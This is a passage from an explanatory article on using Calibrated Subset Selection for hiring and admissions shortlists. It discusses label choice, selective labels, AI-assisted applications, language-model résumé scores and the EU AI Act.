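These figures are an upper limit on the harm at any one cut-off, because a person at risk loses out only if they fall below the cut-off while someone from the same group who is less likely to be qualified is above it. Some of the reversals may also be sampling error. A group that makes up 5% of the 50,000 calibration cases has about 170 members at each of 15 levels, so its observed rate at a middling level is typically off by three or four percentage points. Several neighbouring levels in the paper's citizenship example differ by no more than that.

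In that example, the repair reduced 15 levels to nine. In simulated pools of 100 candidates with a target of five qualified people, the repair made shortlists only slightly longer. The obvious method and an approximate version of calibration within groups both produced longer shortlists than dynamic programming. An employer can keep more levels by allowing small reversals, with a separate limit for each group.

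Okati and colleagues say that their method moves the burden of a poor model from applicants to the decision maker, as Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez say of theirs. Okati and colleagues suggest that an employer left with very few levels after merging should reconsider whether to use the model.

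## Do the assumptions hold in hiring and admissions?

Wang and colleagues name medical trials, invitations to apply for a job, and the first stage of a search engine as uses for their algorithm. Their tests on Census records involved no real hiring or admissions.

The medical trial comes closest of these uses to meeting the requirements of CSS, because it has three advantages that employers and universities lack. A trial protocol defines who is eligible, so two doctors who read the same record should usually agree on the label. Staff can check a random sample of records before the screening starts. The patients also had no reason to shape their records to get into the trial.

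### What counts as qualified

In the Census simulation, "qualified" meant employed. An unemployed accountant counted as unqualified for any job, and an employed nurse counted as qualified for any job. This label is good enough for testing the mathematics, because the guarantee holds for any yes-or-no label, but it gives no evidence about the labels a real employer could record.

An employer could label past candidates as suitable or unsuitable using the interviewers' verdict, a job offer or a performance rating after a year. The verdict is available for the most people but includes any prejudice the interviewers have. The rating measures suitability more closely but is available only for people the employer hired. CSS's guarantee applies to whichever label the employer chooses. If the label is passing the interview, and 70% of those who pass go on to do the job well, then a shortlist with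 an average of five people who would pass
 has an average of 3.5 among them who would do the job well.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, faced this choice with data from a Fortune 500 company that was recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their main label was whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed, so it partly measures whether the applicant wanted the job. The results were similar when they used offers alone. They also had job ratings and promotions for some hires. Scores from models trained to predict hiring were more positively correlated with both than scores from models trained to imitate the recruiters. This gives some support for using hiring as a label, though the group was small and selected.

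In admissions the number of places is fixed, which makes a label harder to define. Suppose a university has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, 600 of whom could complete the degree. If the label is "could complete the degree", the university doesn't need CSS to find enough qualified applicants, because 200 drawn at random would include 120 on average. It needs to decide which of the 600 to take, and a yes-or-no label can't rank them.

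The label "admitted" depends on who else applied. Once 100 people have places, everyone else gets a 0, so the labels are not independent draws. Suppose 80 of the 100 people admitted last year scored above the cut-off. If applications double and the new applicants resemble the old ones, using the same cut-off would imply that 160 people above it will be admitted, even though there are only 100 places.

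A label such as "graduated with a good grade" avoids this because its standard does not depend on the competition. But a university can observe the label only for the students it admitted.

### Labels only for those who got through

CSS needs labels for a random sample of applicants, but an employer usually learns whether applicants are qualified only if it interviews them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

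Suppose 20% of applicants are qualified but 40% of interviewees are, because the earlier screening worked, and that qualified people's scores are distributed the same way in both groups. If the employer runs CSS on 10,000 past interviewees, the share who are qualified and score above any given cut-off is twice the share among applicants. The employer expects 6.2 qualified people per shortlist and gets 3.1. More data of the same kind makes this worse, because the margin shrinks and the true number falls towards 2.5.

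One safe fix is to keep all past applicants in the data and count everyone who was not interviewed as unqualified. This can only understate the share of qualified applicants, so the guarantee still holds, but it may have to be for fewer qualified people. If the employer interviewed ten of every 100 applicants and found four qualified, the data would show only four qualified applicants per pool of 100. Even with data on 100,000 past applicants, CSS could then guarantee three qualified people per pool but not five.

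Li and colleagues used reweighting, which estimates the outcomes of applicants without an interview from those of interviewees with similar résumés. This works if recruiters chose interviewees using only recorded information. Li and colleagues think this is realistic for the company they studied, where recruiters saw largely the same résumés as the researchers and did not meet the applicants. They could also check it, because the company assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. If recruiters had noticed useful things that the data lacked, the applicants chosen by stricter recruiters should have turned out better than those chosen by more lenient ones, but they did not.

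An employer who combined reweighting with CSS would need a new margin, because the current one relies on an inequality for equally weighted cases. Reweighting also cannot help with kinds of applicants whom nobody interviewed.

The lasting solution is to interview some people to learn about them. Li and colleagues compared a standard model, which picks the applicants with the best predictions, with one that also favours applicants whose predictions are uncertain. They estimated that the company would hire 32% of the first model's choices and 27% of the second's, compared with 10% of those recruiters chose. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2% of the first model's choices, 24.3% of the second's and 9.4% of the people the company interviewed.

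Like the standard model, CSS never shortlists anyone below the cut-off. Once an employer relies on it, all new labels come from above the cut-off. Suppose the employer wants to recalibrate with 10,000 new applicants from the same population as before. About half the time, fewer than the required 623 qualified people will be above the old cut-off, and the employer will have no labels to show how far to lower it.

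Using the second model's selections would not solve this, because applicants selected for having uncertain predictions are not a random sample either. Interviewing 1,000 applicants at random would provide one, but about 800 of them would be unqualified.

### Applicants who adapt

Wang and colleagues leave two complications to future work: changes in who applies, and applicants who present themselves strategically.

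The margin happens to absorb some change. With 10,000 past cases, the share of qualified applicants can fall from 20% to about 16% before the average shortlist has fewer than five qualified people, provided that their scores stay the same. With 100,000 past cases, the margin is narrower, and a fall to 18.5% is enough to bring the average below five. A larger set of past cases also usually takes longer to collect, so its oldest cases are more likely to be out of date.

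AI-written applications are a likely cause of such change. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) analyses a model in which an employer sees each applicant's credentials and work history and asks for a "report", such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment, about qualities that these do not show. Applicants can exaggerate, and how hard this is depends on how good they are at producing such material. The employer announces its hiring rule first, and the applicants respond to it.

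A strong report may then come from a strong applicant or from someone who can exaggerate easily. The employer could demand a stronger report if everyone with the same credentials were equally good at exaggerating, but applicants differ in this skill. Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, the benefit of using reports disappears under any hiring rule. The best rule approaches selection on credentials and work history alone, a result they call strategic feature collapse.

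The proof assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at exaggerating is unrelated to quality. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most. They also cite a study in which a writing aid without generative AI made résumés clearer and increased hiring, so writing help does not always make applications less informative.

Exaggeration affects the length of a CSS shortlist more than the number of qualified people on it. The cut-off is fixed, so an unqualified applicant who gets over it with a polished application doesn't displace anyone. As long as polishing never lowers a qualified person's score, the shortlist still has its 6.2 qualified people. But if AI lifts 16 of the 80 unqualified applicants over the cut-off, the employer has to hold 16 more interviews.

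Calibrated Subset Selection's guarantee fails if the employer caps the number of interviews when the shortlist grows. It can also fail if the screening model starts to mark down polished prose, because qualified applicants use AI too. Recalibrating shortens the list again, but applicants may respond to the new cut-off, and the employer then needs new labels.

Qian and Yu propose two tracks. Applicants with strong credentials get in without a report, and some of the others can try to qualify with one. The second track's requirement is so demanding that weak applicants would not find it worthwhile to try, even if they were the best at exaggerating. Few people get in this way, and fewer still when applicants differ more in their skill at exaggerating, but the two tracks together provide almost all the benefit that reports still can. An employer who uses CSS could imitate the first track by leaving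 cover letters out of the score.

### Scores from language models

A good score keeps the shortlist short. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four large language models as a source of scores, using 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India. For each job, one résumé had exactly the required qualifications, and the others lacked up to three of these or had up to three extra qualifications that the employer preferred.

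Roy, Majumdar and Deb asked each model whether it would shortlist a résumé and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. They then looked for the score cut-off that best reproduced the model's decisions. In the table, agreement is the average of the share of shortlist decisions and the share of rejections that the cut-off reproduced.

| Model | Implied cut-off | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
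| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

A candidate with a score of 60 would therefore be interviewed under two of the models and rejected under the other two. Roy and colleagues call the scores poorly calibrated, meaning that the same score means different things in different models. They compared scores with the models' own decisions, not with real applicants' outcomes, so the cut-offs don't show what share of people with a given score are qualified.

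CSS would correct for the difference in scale, because it uses only the order of the scores. If one model scored everyone 20 points higher than another, CSS would set the cut-off 20 points higher and shortlist the same people. For the same reason, a cut-off is valid for only one model, so an employer who changes models, or whose supplier updates one, has to calibrate again.

CSS cannot correct scores that rank applicants in the wrong order, but the study suggests that scores contain more information than yes-or-no decisions. When a software engineer's résumé lost three required qualifications, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, and adding three preferred qualifications raised it to 81.2. Yet the model always shortlisted every version. Asking models to compare résumés was no substitute for scoring them. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came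 second. A comparison also depends on who else is in the pool, whereas CSS needs a score that depends only on the applicant.

Roy and colleagues advise employers to calibrate for each type of job. With CSS, this requires a larger margin. If the employer's 10,000 past cases are spread evenly over 14 jobs, each job has about 714, and the margin raises the target of five qualified people by 4.6 instead of 1.2. A single cut-off for all jobs keeps the margin small, but the guarantee then holds only on average across the jobs, and some of them may regularly get too few qualified people.

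In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models rank candidates correctly, using pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, while many other models of that period did worse. These pairs are easier to rank than most real applicants, who are better than their rivals in some respects and worse in others.

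The same CV can also get different scores from one run to the next. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times each. In a typical run with GPT-6 Luna, 30% of the five best candidates by average score dropped out of the top five. This fell to 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3% for JEV, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Some of these changes came from ties for fifth place.

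The guarantee can hold even when scores are random, as long as the employer scores past and new applicants in the same way. An employer who averages seven scoring runs for each past applicant but uses one run for each new applicant breaks this condition. Even when the guarantee holds, the randomness lengthens the shortlist, and a borderline applicant can get an interview on one run but not on another.

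### What people do with the shortlist

CSS is a filter, so nobody reads the applications it rejects. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, describe a tool for academic vacancies that only suggests the order in which a committee should read the CVs. It starts by comparing each CV with the job posting. Once a committee member has marked three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, the tool trains a small model on these labels, so it needs no labels from past hiring. It updates the model after each new label and discards it when the session ends.

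In a test with 300 artificial CVs, a committee following the tool's order would have found 95% of the relevant candidates after reading 49% of the pile. In an arbitrary order, it would have had to read 95%. Half of the CVs were relevant, so even a perfect order would have required reading 47.5%. The 49% therefore does not apply to other piles. In a simulated pile where 10% of the CVs were relevant, the committee would have had to read 16%.

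Mohammadi and colleagues also found that the stronger candidates in their test had longer CVs, so sorting by length alone put the best ones on top. With new CVs of similar length, the tool still needed only 48% of the CVs. The labels in these tests came from the instructions used to write the CVs, so the results don't show how a real committee would use the tool.

A tool that only sets the reading order can delay an application by mistake, but it can't reject one as a filter can. However, the tool saves reading only if the committee stops before the end of the pile, and it then acts as a filter without a guarantee. The committee had too few labels to provide that guarantee. About two dozen were enough to put the applications in nearly perfect order, but with 24 labelled cases the CSS margin is 25% of the pile, or 75 people out of 300.

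The tool also shows the committee a score for each CV, but even a calibrated score may not help. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) recall an earlier result that people who sensibly put more trust in more confident predictions may never reach the best decisions, even if the confidence is calibrated.

The earlier example of women and men with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 can show why, if the women stand for candidates a recruiter doubts and the men for candidates the recruiter likes. Among the candidates the recruiter doubts, those who score 0.7 are then more often qualified than those who score 0.8. A recruiter who trusts the higher score more will choose those who are less often qualified.

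Corvelo Benz and colleagues therefore want the score to be aligned with human judgement, meaning that a candidate's chance of being qualified never falls when either the score or the recruiter's own confidence rises. They cite evidence that people make better decisions with AI when alignment is closer. They also prove that alignment makes it easier to learn from experience how far to trust a score, because the recruiter needs to learn only one cut-off for each level of their confidence. The proof assumes that people learn the true outcome after every decision, but a recruiter rarely learns whether a rejected applicant was qualified.

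CSS avoids the problem of trust if the employer passes on only the shortlisted names. But the recruiter then can't use their own knowledge to help anyone below the cut-off. Wang and colleagues call it crucial to understand how screening algorithms can best support human decisions, which may themselves be biased.

The EU's AI Act can apply to a screening tool even when people make the final choice. The European Commission classes tools that rank or shortlist job applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can override them. Its guidance on *Education and vocational training* also classes systems that evaluate applications for admission as high-risk, with a possible exception for purely preparatory tasks. An amending law postponed the start of the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).
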